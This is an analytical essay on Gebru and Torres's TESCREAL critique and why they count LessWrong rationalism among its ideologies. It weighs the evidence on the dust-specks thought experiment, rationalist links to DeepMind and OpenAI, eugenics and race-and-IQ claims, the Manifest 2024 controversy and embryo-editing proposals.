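# Why Gebru and Torres count rationalism among the TESCREAL ideologies, and how critics have answered

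## Who the rationalists are and how the acronym was coined

TESCREAL (pronounced "tess-cree-all") is an acronym for seven ideologies: transhumanism, Extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, Rationalism, Effective Altruism and longtermism. The computer scientist Timnit Gebru and the philosopher Émile P. Torres introduced it in 2023 and set out the argument behind it in the journal First Monday in April 2024. They argue that the seven form one bundle, which descends from the eugenics movement of the twentieth century and does much to explain why companies want to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system that would match or exceed people across most tasks. The R refers to the community around LessWrong, a website that began as a forum on how to reason well. Its link to eugenics is less obvious than transhumanism's, so the case for including it needs more explanation.

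### The rationalist community

The writer Sheon Han, in *Rat Traps*, traces rationalist writing to the comment section of Overcoming Bias, a group blog about errors of judgement. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a self-taught AI researcher who had dropped out of high school, was a prominent contributor to the blog in the late 2000s. In 2009 he spun off LessWrong from the comment section as a forum for "applied rationality". His long series of posts, which readers call the Sequences, became the rationalist community's founding texts. Within a few years other contributors, among them Scott Alexander and Katja Grace, had their own blogs.

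The members shared a project of finding and correcting cognitive biases, the systematic mistakes in human judgement that the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky had documented. Their favourite tool is Bayesian reasoning, which means holding beliefs as probabilities and adjusting them for each new piece of evidence by the amount that probability theory prescribes. This has little to do with rationalism in philosophy, the doctrine associated with Descartes that reason is the source of knowledge. The two are close to opposites in their view of human reason. The older tradition trusted it, but Kleske (2026) observes in *Rationalists*, a critical primer on the movement, that the LessWrong kind regards it as faulty and in need of repair.

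Most rationalists don't appear to be libertarians, though outsiders often assume they are. Han cites the 2024 survey of readers of Alexander's blog Astral Codex Ten, the closest thing the community has to a census, in which only about 20% called themselves libertarian, against 35% "liberal" and 30% "social democratic". The figures are rough because the survey covers the readers of one blog.

Yudkowsky had been writing about superintelligent machines for some eight years when he founded LessWrong. According to Kleske, he started a mailing list called SL4 in 2001 to discuss superintelligence. The bibliography of *Growth, degrowth, and the challenge of artificial superintelligence* (2019) lists *Creating Friendly AI*, which Yudkowsky wrote in 2001 for the Singularity Institute, the organisation he founded to work on superintelligence. The institute renamed itself the Machine Intelligence Research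 Institute (MIRI) in January 2013. LessWrong's readers did not necessarily come for AI. Han, who found the blogs in 2015 and never joined the community, remembers AI as one interest among many, alongside decision theory, book reviews and advice on memorising things.

### The other six ideologies

Torres went through the letters one by one in Truthdig's *The Acronym Behind Our Wildest AI Dreams and Nightmares*, an article of June 2023. They stand in roughly the order in which the movements appeared. Apart from Rationalism, the ideologies are:

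- Transhumanism is the view that people should use technology to enhance themselves radically, with far longer lives, greater intelligence or new senses, perhaps until they become a new, "posthuman" kind of being.
- Extropianism was the first organised transhumanist movement, active mainly in the late 1980s and the 1990s, and has since merged into its successors.
- Singularitarianism gives the central place to the "Singularity", the point at which technological progress outruns human comprehension, perhaps because an AI has begun to improve itself.
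- Cosmism, in the modern version of the AI researcher Ben Goertzel, looks forward to people merging with machines, spreading through space and re-engineering the universe itself.
- Effective Altruism is a movement that uses evidence and explicit calculation to work out how a person can do the most good with their money or career.
- Longtermism is the ethical view that improving the far future should be a top priority, because most of the people who could ever exist would live then.

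Critics of the acronym do not necessarily dispute the definitions. Ozy Brennan's *The "TESCREAL" Bungle* describes transhumanism in much the same terms and even uses the same example of giving people echolocation.

Torres's account of rationalism is more contentious. Torres says that building a technological utopia will require many smart people to do many smart things, so it makes sense to find out how to optimise "smartness", and that rationalism is the attempt to do so. LessWrong's stated aim, which the organisation Globaia quotes in its digest of the First Monday paper, is "improving human reasoning and decision-making". Both descriptions have people training themselves to think better, but Torres adds that the reason for the training is to build a utopia.

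At a live online event in July 2023, Truthdig's *What's Behind the Race to Create Artificial General Intelligence?* (2023), Gebru divided the acronym into two halves. She described the first four letters, TESC, as the transhumanist part. The last four, REAL, do not have to be transhumanist, she said, although longtermists seemed to her very much like transhumanists. She saw a utilitarian habit of maximising some quantity in all seven ideologies. That shared habit is a looser connection than shared descent from eugenics, and it leaves open how much of what she and Torres say about transhumanism applies to a rationalist who is not a transhumanist.

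### Three senses of eugenics

Gebru and Torres divide eugenics into two waves. First-wave eugenics goes back to Francis Galton's work after Darwin, and it tried to change a population's traits over generations by controlling who had children. Jaiswal (2025) describes the first wave's two methods in *The TESCREAL Bundle*, a summary of their paper for the Montreal AI Ethics Institute. "Positive" eugenics raised the frequency of traits that eugenicists thought desirable, and "negative" eugenics kept people they judged unfit from passing on their genes.

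Gebru and Torres use "second-wave eugenics" to mean changing people's traits through technology, which could in theory work within a single generation. Jaiswal says second-wave eugenicists emerged in the 1990s, while Torres, in Truthdig's transcript of the live event, describes the wave as a response to the genetic engineering of the 1970s, with nanotechnology and AI added later as hoped-for methods.

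Philosophers use the term "liberal eugenics" for enhancement that individuals or parents choose without state compulsion. Torres said at the event that transhumanism is "uncontroversially" a version of it, and that a liberal programme would probably turn out illiberal in practice.

The word "eugenics" therefore covers both a state that sterilises people against their will and a couple who pay for a genetic test. Someone can accept that transhumanism is liberal eugenics in the philosophers' sense and still deny that it inherited anything objectionable from the first wave. Gebru and Torres know this, and they rely on a further claim as well as the definition, which is that the old prejudices about race, class and disability survived the change of method. That claim needs evidence about what particular people believe.

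### The two authors

Gebru came to the subject from studying bias in AI systems. She co-led Google's Ethical AI team until December 2020, when Google fired her for refusing to withdraw a paper on the dangers of large language models, according to The Stanford Daily's *‘Utopia for Whom?’* (2023). Mike Solana, in a hostile commentary titled *Robots are Racist*, says instead that she offered to resign unless Google met a list of demands, and that Google accepted her resignation. She founded the Distributed AI Research Institute (DAIR) in 2021 and is also a co-founder of the nonprofit Black in AI.

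Torres writes about the history and ethics of human extinction, and used to belong to the movement they now attack. They worked for years among people who study existential risks (threats that could end humanity or permanently ruin its prospects), a group that became known as longtermists after the word was coined in 2017. This history can count for or against Torres, who knows the literature from the inside but also has a break with old colleagues to justify. Torres says that as a member they did not notice how common discriminatory attitudes were in the community, because they had not explored every corner of it and were perhaps "a bit oblivious".

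Gebru had the idea for a paper. She told the Truthdig audience that she was primarily interested in "the eugenics angle of the whole AGI movement", from why people want AGI to what they imagine it will do, and that she approached Torres about writing on it. She had known effective altruists for more than a decade and found them irritating, but had mostly been able to avoid them until their money and ideas reached the centre of her field. Torres had long been familiar with the texts. Gebru said that she reads such material only when she absolutely has to, and that when she did, she was surprised by how direct the link to eugenics was.

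Gebru and Torres came up with the acronym while drafting their paper, because the same people kept appearing in connection with several ideologies and they had to keep explaining who belonged to which. Torres's example was the Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom, a transhumanist who took part in the Extropian movement in the 1990s, expects a singularity, and is a colleague of the cosmist Goertzel. Bostrom also has close ties to the rationalists and the effective altruists, and he helped to found longtermism. Torres said that repeating all this for one figure after another was "unmanageable", so the two proposed a single word.

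The word is unobjectionable as a shorthand, and using it that way does not commit anyone to the view that the seven movements are really one. But Torres soon went further, inviting readers in the Truthdig article to think of the ideologies as "a single entity extended across time", each growing out of earlier ones, like suburbs that have spread until no clear borders remain between them. Establishing this historical thesis would take evidence about the movements themselves. Bostrom's membership in many of them is not enough, since one person can belong to several movements that have little to do with each other.

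### From draft to publication

Gebru was presenting the argument in public more than a year before the paper came out. The Stanford Daily reported on 15 February 2023 that she had told about 150 people at Stanford that evening that AGI has roots in first-wave eugenics and that both come with talk of utopia and apocalypse. She and Torres first used the acronym that year in a draft of the paper, which was still unpublished in June. Gebru had apparently also used it in a recorded talk by the spring, since Solana's commentary refers to an article by Yudkowsky in TIME as a week old. Torres writes "I coined the term" and describes the paper as joint work, while DAIR's *TESCREAL* page credits both of them with coining it.

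The press was using the acronym before First Monday published the paper in April 2024. Dave Troy, in *Understanding TESCREAL*, used it in The Washington Spectator to explain what he saw as Silicon Valley's turn to the right. The Financial Times, Business Insider and VentureBeat had all used or looked into the term by 15 June 2023, when Torres (2023) explained the letters in *The Acronym Behind Our Wildest AI Dreams and Nightmares* for Truthdig. The live event with Gebru followed on 28 July. More recently, *Whose Safety?* (2026), a paper on anti-Blackness and AI safety, builds on the framework, and Eric Sammons (2026), in *Meet TESCREAL, Silicon Valley’s New Faith*, presented TESCREAL to the readers of a Catholic magazine as a new religion.

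The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen, one of the people the acronym was aimed at, was also an early adopter of it. For a while his Twitter profile described him as a "TESCREAList", next to the words "AI accelerationist", though it is hard to tell whether he meant it or was teasing his critics. He is a poor guide to what rationalists think, because accelerationists want AGI as fast as possible and consider the danger low, whereas Yudkowsky is the best-known of the "doomers", who expect AGI to kill everyone. Truthdig's article applies the label to both men on the ground that they share a vision of the future and disagree about the odds of reaching it.

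How many people count as TESCREALists depends on the definition. Torres's article first defines a TESCREAList as "someone who endorses most or all of this bundle", and later as anyone with links to more than one of the seven ideologies. The First Monday paper includes anyone who, in its authors' judgement, appears to endorse any of them. A LessWrong regular who cares only about cognitive bias would therefore count only under the paper's definition.

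### What the paper argues

One of the two main claims in the abstract, which the Center for Genetics and Society reproduces, is an engineering argument that the promise of a "safe AGI" is empty. A system with a specific application can go through standard tests because its makers know what it should do and under what conditions. AGI has no such specification, so nobody can draw up appropriate tests for it. By Jaiswal's summary, Gebru and Torres want researchers to build "well-defined, well-scoped systems" instead.

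Gebru and Torres also try to explain why anyone would want to build AGI. They argue that the values behind the goal come from the Anglo-American eugenics tradition of the twentieth century. As a result, according to DAIR's *The TESCREAL Bundle* page, the old eugenicists' discriminatory attitudes "remain widespread within the movement to build AGI". They say the resulting systems harm marginalised groups and concentrate power, and that talk of safety and benefiting humanity helps the systems' makers avoid accountability.

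Whether AGI is testable does not depend on whether the goal of building it has ugly origins. Rationalism bears only on the claim about origins, for which Gebru and Torres draw on the writings of leading figures, investigative reporting about money and organisations, and histories of eugenics and transhumanism. They also limit that claim. Torres grants that Microsoft and Google want profits, and Gebru and Torres acknowledge in the paper that many people who work on AGI do not hold these views or know how close they are to people who do.

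## How Gebru and Torres connect rationalism to the pursuit of AGI

In a Twitter thread of March 2023, Torres gave four reasons for treating the seven ideologies as one bundle: the ideologies descend from eugenics, the same people belong to several of them, they share a utopian picture of the future, and they have influenced the people who build AI. Gebru and Torres group the reasons a little differently in their First Monday paper. According to Jaiswal's summary, they treat ancestry and membership together there, pair utopia with apocalypse, and make a separate point of discriminatory attitudes. The claim of eugenic ancestry needs a different kind of evidence from the others, about history and about what people have said on race and IQ. The claims about membership, outlook and influence concern AGI, and any of them could be true of transhumanists and false of rationalists.

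### What rationalism is supposed to contribute

Some rationalist writing supports Torres's claim that rationalists sharpen their minds to build a utopia. Luke Muehlhauser, who used to work with Yudkowsky on AI safety, wrote that the world "must be saved by mathematicians, computer scientists, and philosophers", a line Torres quotes in Truthdig. LessWrong's team are also open about caring more about AI than about cognitive bias. According to Globaia's digest, Gebru and Torres quote the site's welcome page, where the team describe themselves as "predominantly motivated by trying to cause powerful AI outcomes to be good".

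Both statements fit Torres's account, but they fit a simple fear of AI equally well, and the dates make fear the more likely explanation. Torres said at Truthdig's live event that Yudkowsky had once expected the Singularity to be wonderful and grew anxious about it in the early 2000s. In 2009, Yudkowsky opened LessWrong, a forum to teach people to reason. By Torres's own chronology, he had stopped taking utopia for granted years earlier.

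When someone asked Yudkowsky how many people could be allowed to die to prevent AGI, he answered that enough should survive to rebuild, because then "there's still a chance of reaching the stars someday". Brennan grants that Yudkowsky and Andreessen share several assumptions, including that minds descended from ours can and should spread across the stars. This gives some support to the claim of a shared outlook, at least among the leading figures, but they don't agree on pursuing AGI. In the reference entry *TESCREAL*, Torres ascribes to the movement the view that humanity must build AGI as quickly as possible while making sure that its builders can control it, whereas Yudkowsky wants work on AGI stopped.

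Torres explains effective altruism as what happens when rationalists turn from rationality to morality. They keep optimising with the same tools, above all expected value, which is the sum of each possible outcome's value multiplied by its probability. The Spectator's *The end is nigh* gives this some support, calling Yudkowsky a key thinker behind effective altruism and describing its founders as part of the wider rationalist movement. But effective altruists began with global poverty, as Globaia's digest acknowledges, and Gebru first heard of the idea, more than ten years before the event, as a plan to use data to give money away efficiently. People who already wanted to help the poor and found the rationalists' tools useful would have produced much the same movement. Which account is right matters because much of the money that Gebru and Torres trace to AI companies came from effective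 altruists.

### Maximising, and the case of torture and dust specks

Torres agreed with Gebru at the event that a habit of maximising runs through all seven ideologies. Torres said a person can be a transhumanist, an effective altruist or a longtermist without being a utilitarian, but that in practice utilitarianism has influenced all of them. The habit extends to whatever a person values, Torres said: "if it's jazz concerts, the more the better". Torres's main example of the habit among rationalists is a thought experiment by Yudkowsky.

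Yudkowsky published the thought experiment on 30 October 2007, more than a year before LessWrong existed, and the site's readers later put it up for discussion again as *[SEQ RERUN] Torture vs. Dust Specks*. The reader must choose between torturing one person horribly for fifty years and putting a speck of dust in the eye of each of 3↑↑↑3 people. (Torres tells the story with an eyelash.) The arrows are a notation for very large numbers. 3↑3 is 3 × 3 × 3, or 27, and 3↑↑3 is 3 to the power of 27, about 7.6 trillion. 3↑↑↑3 is 3 to the power of 3 to the power of 3 and so on, with 7.6 trillion threes, which is vastly more than the number of atoms in the observable universe.

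Yudkowsky chose the torture, reasoning that if a speck does a small harm *s* and the torture does a great harm *T*, then *N* specks do more harm than the torture once *N* exceeds *T* divided by *s*. In *How bad is the torture option?*, a LessWrong reader estimated the figures by supposing that a brain has ten perceptions a second and that a moment of torture is 2¹⁹ (524,288) times as bad as a speck. Fifty years contain about 16 billion such moments (the reader wrote one and a half billion, apparently having lost the factor of ten). The torture then equals about eight quadrillion specks, or about a million for every person now alive. Even if the reader had underrated torture by a factor of a trillion, 3↑↑↑3 specks would still be worse.

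The multiplication has to be legitimate. A speck must count as some harm, and specks and torture must lie on a single scale, so that some finite number of specks equals the torture. The most contested assumption is that harms to different people add up. A commenter on *Infinite Dust Specks Are Worse Than One Torture* rejects it, arguing that suffering exists only within somebody's consciousness, so a trillion specks in a trillion eyes are a trillion separate minor harms that never combine into one large pain.

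Another commenter there defends the single scale by asking whether you would accept ten years of annoying pain to avoid a 10⁻¹⁰⁰ chance of a tenth of a second of excruciating pain. Almost nobody would, which suggests that enough mild pain can outweigh extreme pain. But this example involves only one person, so it doesn't answer the objection about separate people.

The usual argument against that objection proceeds in small steps. Torturing a thousand people for one day less than fifty years seems worse than torturing one person for the full fifty. Torturing a million people very slightly less than that seems worse still, and enough such steps lead to the conclusion that a vast number of dust specks is worse than the original torture. Anyone who rejects this conclusion has to name a step at which a thousandfold increase in victims doesn't outweigh a barely noticeable reduction in what each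 of them suffers. That is awkward, but many philosophers would rather accept it than choose the torture. In *Infinite Dust Specks Are Worse Than One Torture*, the blogger Bentham's Bulldog (2026) quotes Torres's use of the example and sides with the utilitarians.

Torres presents torture as the answer you reach if you "really are rational" and set emotion aside. Gebru went further and said that rationalism felt to her like a resolution to act like robots. But Yudkowsky's follow-up, *The “Intuitions” Behind “Utilitarianism”*, discusses Paul Gowder's objection that both answers rest on intuition. Gowder's point seems right, and it weakens Torres's use of the case too. Bayesian reasoning has no bearing on whether one person's discomfort should be added to another's, so a good rationalist could choose the specks. The case is evidence about Yudkowsky's ethics, and about those of other rationalists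 only to the extent that they agree with him.

### Whether anyone acts on it

Brennan replies that Torres seems to be objecting to analytic moral philosophy. Philosophers routinely ask whether to save one child or ten embryos from a burning building, or whether to tell the truth to a Nazi at the door, to find where people's intuitions conflict with their stated principles. Almost nobody acts on the answers, and Brennan cites studies by Joshua Rust and Eric Schwitzgebel in which professional ethicists mostly ignored the findings of their own field. Nobody could face the choice about the specks, since it involves more people than there are atoms in the universe, and Torres has found little evidence that rationalists acted on the conclusions of such cases.

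This settles the literal case. But Brennan concedes that rationalists and effective altruists are unusual in acting on some of the conclusions of moral philosophy, "and there, of course, comes the danger". They call declining to follow an argument to its end "getting off the crazy train", and Brennan says they find it hard to give a principled reason for getting off at one stop rather than the next.

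The argument for working on AGI can have the same form as the one about specks, with a tiny probability in place of a tiny harm. Torres quotes a calculation by Bostrom that starts from a 1% chance of 10⁵² future digital lives, or 10⁵⁰ expected lives. Lowering the risk of extinction by a billionth of a billionth of a percentage point (10⁻²⁰) would then be worth 10³⁰ lives, far more than the number of people now alive. Anyone who accepts this calculation has a reason to put AGI before poverty, even if their own effect on AGI would be slight.

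Brennan denies that people worry about AI for this reason. They generally expect advanced AI within the century and think the danger is substantial, and no significant number have rearranged their lives around a one-in-a-billion chance. Philosophers in the movement mostly treat arguments from tiny probabilities as paradoxes to be solved. But Gebru said that more than ten years before the event, someone back from an effective altruism conference told her that even a minuscule chance of a superintelligence wanting to extinguish humanity made stopping it the most important thing to do, because so many people would live in the future. One remembered conversation shows that some people made the argument seriously, but not how common it was.

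Part of the disagreement comes from confusing a small risk with a small reduction in a large one. Bostrom's calculation is about the reduction. A person who thinks AGI has an even chance of killing everyone can still believe that their own work will barely change the odds, just as a voter can care about an election that a single vote won't decide. Such a person already has a reason to do the work in the eight billion people alive now, and the number of future lives strengthens it. Brennan is probably right about what motivates most rationalists today, and the dust specks thought experiment does little to explain why they work on AI.

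### How far the memberships overlap

At the live event, Gebru said the ideologies share one acronym because their memberships overlap. She said the members "all go to the same conferences" and take part in each other's movements, and that effective altruists are heavily involved in rationalism. The *Rationalist community* page on Kris Yotam's wiki also describes a "large overlap" with effective altruism and with transhumanism, but adds that the community's borders are blurry and that members dispute them. Neither Gebru nor the wiki page quantifies the overlap. The share of LessWrong readers who call themselves effective altruists or transhumanists would be much better evidence than a remark about conferences, since the people who attend every conference may not be typical of the site's readers.

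Globaia's digest of the First Monday paper lists prominent figures for each ideology, which allows a rough count of the leaders. Under rationalism, it lists Yudkowsky, Scott Alexander and three wealthy backers: Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn, investor Peter Thiel and Vitalik Buterin, who created the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum. Of these five, only Yudkowsky is also listed elsewhere, as an active Extropian in the 1990s and as founder of the Singularity Institute. Bostrom, Torres's usual example of someone who belongs to every TESCREAL ideology, is listed under four, but not under rationalism.

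The institutions overlap more than the names do. MIRI, formerly the Singularity Institute, appears under singularitarianism, rationalism and longtermism. Tallinn co-founded two of the bodies that the digest assigns to longtermism: the Future of Life Institute, which Torres says runs largely on Buterin's money, and Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk. Rationalism is therefore closely tied to the neighbouring ideologies through founders and donors. Even a large overlap among ordinary members could leave out most of them.

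### From LessWrong to the AI companies

The best-supported link between rationalists and an AI company is with DeepMind. Yudkowsky hosted an annual AI conference, the Singularity Summit, with Thiel's money. Demis Hassabis, one of DeepMind's founders, met Thiel there and secured his backing for the company, according to the database LittleSis. The Spectator also says that Yudkowsky helped introduce DeepMind's founders to their first funder. Neither account is first-hand, but they agree. Torres says Tallinn also invested early, so two of the three backers listed under rationalism funded DeepMind.

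Gebru also places DeepMind's founders, "especially Shane Legg", within the TESCREAL bundle, but gives no details. If she could support that claim, it would matter more than the funding. Hassabis already had a company to finance when he approached Thiel, so their meeting explains some of DeepMind's funding but not where its founders got the idea of building AGI.

Thiel's firm, Founders Fund, may also have had ordinary commercial motives. Shortform (2026), summarising a podcast interview with Hassabis's biographer Sebastian Mallaby, credits the DeepMind investment to Luke Nosek, a partner who championed it when most people thought AI was a dead end. According to Mallaby, the greatest returns in venture capital come from improbable bets, and Thiel gave his partners the freedom to make them. An investor who believes that would not need a philosophy about the Singularity to back DeepMind, although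 it presumably helped that Thiel was funding conferences on the subject.

For OpenAI, the evidence is a statement by its chief executive, Sam Altman. The Spectator reports that he credited Yudkowsky with being "critical in the decision" to start the company. Altman was there and should know, but the remark may have been partly a tease, since Yudkowsky thinks such companies will kill everyone.

The compliment fits the mechanism Gebru described at the event. Google bought DeepMind, and people who feared what a badly made AGI might do, including Elon Musk, founded OpenAI as a rival that would build it properly. By her account, some of OpenAI's staff later decided that it was not close enough to effective altruism and left to found Anthropic. *Whose Safety?* argues more generally that the threat of apocalypse spurs people to develop AGI first rather than stopping them from developing it. If this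 is right, rationalists could have hastened AGI by warning about it. Gebru and Torres would need to show only that ambitious people heard the warnings and decided to build AGI before somebody worse did, not that rationalists wanted utopia.

Anthropic's early funding is weaker evidence of a connection to rationalism. Gebru said in 2023 that the company had received hundreds of millions of dollars from "TESCREAL billionaires", and that most of its money came from Sam Bankman-Fried, the founder of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX. Bankman-Fried was an effective altruist who, after a conversation with William MacAskill, one of the movement's founders, set out to get rich so that he could give to charity. His money counts as a rationalist contribution only if Torres is right that effective altruism is rationalism applied to morality.

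The movement influenced researchers late, and mostly by changing what they feared. Torres recalls that when they were active in the movement, its members struggled to interest Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two pioneers of deep learning, in superintelligence. Gebru agrees that neither man belonged to the TESCREAL bundle, and that deep learning had existed for decades before its practitioners began working with companies such as DeepMind and OpenAI. She blames Bengio's change of mind on the physicist Max Tegmark of the Future of Life Institute, and connects Hinton's to his former student Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI. By her account, the technique behind today's systems came from outside the bundle, and Bengio took a fear of AGI from Tegmark.

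## The claim that rationalism carries on eugenics

Gebru and Torres claim that rationalism descends from first-wave eugenics through transhumanism, and that the attitudes of first-wave eugenicists to intelligence, race and heredity persist in the movement. Either claim could be true without the other. Even if rationalists helped to start some AI companies, that would not connect them with eugenics.

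### From Julian Huxley to LessWrong

Transhumanism has eugenicist origins. The biologist Julian Huxley, president of the British Eugenics Society from 1959 to 1962, wrote in 1950 that if enough people came to "believe in transhumanism", humanity would be "on the threshold of a new kind of existence". Torres recounts this history in Truthdig's *Nick Bostrom, Longtermism, and the Eternal Return of Eugenics*, and adds that the rise of Nazism had persuaded Huxley that eugenicists should reject racism. Max More and Tom Morrow founded the Extropy Institute, a transhumanist organisation, in 1988. Yudkowsky was an active Extropian in the 1990s, before he started LessWrong.

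The link from the Extropians to LessWrong is weaker than the link from Huxley to the Extropians. Huxley and the Extropians shared a doctrine, transhumanism, but LessWrong's founding texts draw far more on Kahneman and Tversky than on Huxley. LessWrong's connection to the Extropians is Yudkowsky himself, and presumably some readers who followed him from one to the other.

Gebru and Torres argue, in Jaiswal's summary, that all seven ideologies "have a common genealogy" because all are closely connected to transhumanism. Globaia's digest of their paper has an entry on each ideology's lineage, but the one for rationalism describes present-day attitudes rather than an ancestor: an "obsession with intelligence and IQ", approving citations of the political scientist Charles Murray, and public worry about "dysgenic" trends, meaning a decline in a population's inherited abilities. The case that rationalism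 carries on eugenics therefore depends mostly on the claim that eugenic attitudes persist within it.

In *Against TESCREALISM*, Bentham's Bulldog objects that Torres treats "coming out of" eugenics as transitive. If a eugenicist started one movement and it later mingled with another, the second is supposed to be eugenicist too, as though having a eugenicist great-great-grandfather made someone a eugenicist. The blogger calls this the genetic fallacy, or judging an idea by its origin, and asks whether we should also discard everything that derives from the philosopher John Rawls, who supported eugenics.

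This seems right as a reply to the argument from descent. Galton developed the statistical ideas of correlation and regression as well as eugenics, but a drug trial that uses those ideas doesn't carry on his eugenic programme. Ancestry can be a reason to look for inherited prejudice, but it doesn't show that the prejudice is there. The objection doesn't apply to the claim about attitudes, which concerns what people believe now and, if true, would be just as damaging without any historical link to Huxley.

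### What prominent figures have said

People can be interested in IQ without holding eugenic attitudes. Many psychologists think that IQ tests measure something useful and that genes explain part of the difference between individuals. The belief that genes explain differences in average scores between races is much closer to what many eugenicists thought, and *Silicon Valley Is Reviving the Discredited and Discriminatory Idea of ‘Race Science’*, an opinion piece in Scientific American, treats it as refuted. Torres conflates the two views, and calls IQ itself "highly dubious" partly because the physicist Richard Feynman scored only 126. One surprising score is weak evidence against a test that people use to predict averages.

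Torres's most shocking example is an email that Bostrom sent to the Extropians' mailing list in 1996, when he was a 23-year-old graduate student. He wrote that black people were less intelligent than white people and used a racial slur. In January 2023, after hearing that someone was searching the list's archives, Bostrom published an apology in which he repudiated the email and called the slur "repulsive". He left it to others to debate whether genes play any role in differences between groups. Torres fairly objects that Bostrom didn't withdraw his claim about intelligence in the apology, and points out that in 2002 he listed "dysgenic pressures" among the risks to humanity's future.

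But Bostrom is not one of the people Gebru and Torres list as rationalists. Some members of the mailing list objected to his email at the time, and Yudkowsky isn't answerable for it just because he belonged to the same movement. PELTIV, a score that the Centre for Effective Altruism tested for rating people's expected usefulness, is likewise only indirect evidence about LessWrong. Carla Cremer, a former effective altruist, reported in 2023 that a candidate would lose points for an IQ of 100 and could earn them only for an IQ above 120. This is good evidence that an effective altruist organisation was preoccupied with IQ.

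Two of Torres's examples concern Yudkowsky. In 2012 someone asked him how he would design a eugenics programme and told him to be creative. He recommended starting with textbooks on animal breeding, and suggested taxing or paying parents according to how much their child was likely to cost or benefit society. A government that did this would be practising eugenics by almost any definition. Torres concedes that the answer was "a fictional exercise", not a serious proposal, but thinks it shows how comfortable the community is with the subject.

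The other is a 2019 tweet in which Yudkowsky was alarmed that IQs seemed to be falling in Norway. He observed that the fall appeared within families, "so it's not due to immigration or dysgenic reproduction". If younger brothers score lower than older brothers with the same parents, the cause can't be a change in which people are having children. Yudkowsky was ruling out the eugenicists' explanation, which at most he thought worth checking, though Torres presents the tweet as further evidence that rationalism carries on eugenics.

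The evidence about Scott Alexander is stronger. In a private 2014 email, which the recipient made public in 2021, he wrote that "human biodiversity" was "probably partially correct", and asked the recipient never to tell anyone he had said so. Adherents use the term human biodiversity, or HBD, for the view that groups of people differ in traits such as intelligence for genetic reasons. Alexander had no audience to provoke, and his request for secrecy suggests that he meant what he wrote.

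Alexander has also argued on Astral Codex Ten that dysgenics is real. His reasoning, which Truthdig quotes, is that educated people have fewer children, so if they also have higher genetic intelligence on average, the population's genetic intelligence must fall. He thought the people who deny this had no good answer, but that the change was too slow to be "apocalyptic". His argument is about education, not race, and Torres doesn't report that he proposed interfering with who has children, but Galton's followers had the same worry.

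Torres adds that Alexander has "publicly aligned himself" with Murray, co-author of *The Bell Curve* (1994), a book notorious for its treatment of race and IQ. When The New York Times made the same connection in 2021, Alexander replied that he had agreed with Murray about poverty, not about race. Most of the others Torres names as sympathetic to Murray, such as the podcaster Sam Harris and Bostrom's collaborator Anders Sandberg, are better known as friends of effective altruism or as transhumanists. The case about rationalists' attitudes to race therefore rests heavily on Alexander. His views matter because he is one of the community's most widely read writers, but they don't show how many of his readers agree with him.

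### The conference at Lighthaven

On 16 June 2024 the Guardian reported on Manifest, a festival about prediction markets, where people bet on future events. It had taken place that month at Lighthaven, a Berkeley venue run by Lightcone Infrastructure, the organisation behind LessWrong. The reporters, Jason Wilson and Ali Winston, used the TESCREAL label and wrote that the venue had hosted racists and eugenicists. They named, among others, Richard Hanania, who wrote white-nationalist commentary under a pseudonym in the early 2010s, and Jonathan Anomaly, an academic whose papers include "Defending Eugenics".

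An attendee replied in Quillette's *In Defence of Manifest 2024* (2024) that the report was full of errors. For instance, the reporters had mistaken a grant programme for a prediction market, and Lightcone's chief executive, Oliver Habryka, denied their claim that FTX money had helped to buy the venue. The attendee also complained that the report left out Hanania's apology for his past and did not engage with Anomaly's arguments. The Guardian eventually made corrections, but the factual errors mostly concerned money and ownership, and the people it had named as speakers were on the programme.

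Austin Chen, one of the organisers, defended the guest list in *Why so many "racists" at Manifest?* (2024). He said he had invited about 40 of the 60 or so special guests himself, and asked people to direct any anger at him rather than at Lighthaven. He had invited Hanania for his support of prediction markets, despite finding some of Hanania's tweets "quite distasteful", and Anomaly because he had enjoyed one of Anomaly's talks on embryo screening. A co-founder had invited Steve Hsu and Razib Khan, to whom critics also objected. Chen said that most sessions were uncontroversial, which is supported by the list of 57 speakers, including philosophers, forecasters and AI researchers.

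*My experience at the recently controversial conference/festival on prediction markets* (2024) gives a more troubling account of Manifest, although its pseudonymous writer mostly enjoyed the event. The writer also attended two gatherings before it, one of them LessOnline, and described all three as "very rationalist-coded". They put eight special guests at LessOnline and Manifest "under the eugenics/HBD label", not counting Alexander or Hsu, and reported that some other attendees used euphemisms such as an interest in "demographics" to test how strangers would take racist remarks. The writer thought the Guardian's article was flawed but its main point true, and didn't know how representative the events were of rationalists in the area.

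The eight guests made up at most about one in seven of Manifest's listed speakers. That is still far more than one would expect at a forecasting festival if the organisers had chosen speakers without regard to the subject or the guests' notoriety. Chen said he wanted people who disagreed with each other and was curious about embryo screening. Those reasons explain some of the excess, and he could have held them without agreeing with anybody's views on race.

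This openness is harder on some people than on others. In the comments on Chen's post, a black attendee described almost staying away because of Hanania, and then walking past a conversation in which someone asked Hanania why black people "perform so poorly in so many domains". The attendee found many of the "edgy" guests friendly and felt fine afterwards, but thought that many people wouldn't. A professional forecaster wrote that he doesn't attend because of such guests. Chen had worried about "evaporative cooling", in which too many provocative guests drive reasonable people away and leave a more extreme group behind.

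Torres wrote that influential longtermists had "expressed, promoted or at least tolerated" racist views. Manifest is good evidence that part of the rationalist community tolerates people with such views, and it suggests that some attendees share them. It doesn't show what most rationalists think, because Manifest sold tickets to anyone and Lightcone rents Lighthaven to outside groups.

### Genetic enhancement as a backup plan

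Some rationalists openly want to change heredity. In February 2025, two LessWrong users, GeneSmith and kman, published *How to Make Superbabies*, a plan for editing embryos to make children healthier and much more intelligent. Parents who use IVF can already pay to have their embryos ranked by predicted IQ, but each additional embryo adds less to the expected gain. By the post's figures, the best of ten embryos would score about 6 IQ points above the parents' average, the best of 100 about 10.5, and the best of 500 about 12.

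The gain levels off because the best of ten random draws lies about 1.5 standard deviations above the average, and the best of 500 only about three. The figures fit a standard deviation of about four points in the embryos' predicted scores. Editing avoids this limit because the effects of separate edits add up, and GeneSmith and kman estimate that 500 edits would raise IQ by about 50 points. Nobody can do this yet. GeneSmith and kman say the state of the art is about ten edits in a stem cell, and nobody has yet shown how to get from an edited stem cell to a human baby. Two weeks after publishing, they cut their estimate of the gain in life expectancy to a third of the original figure because of a mistake.

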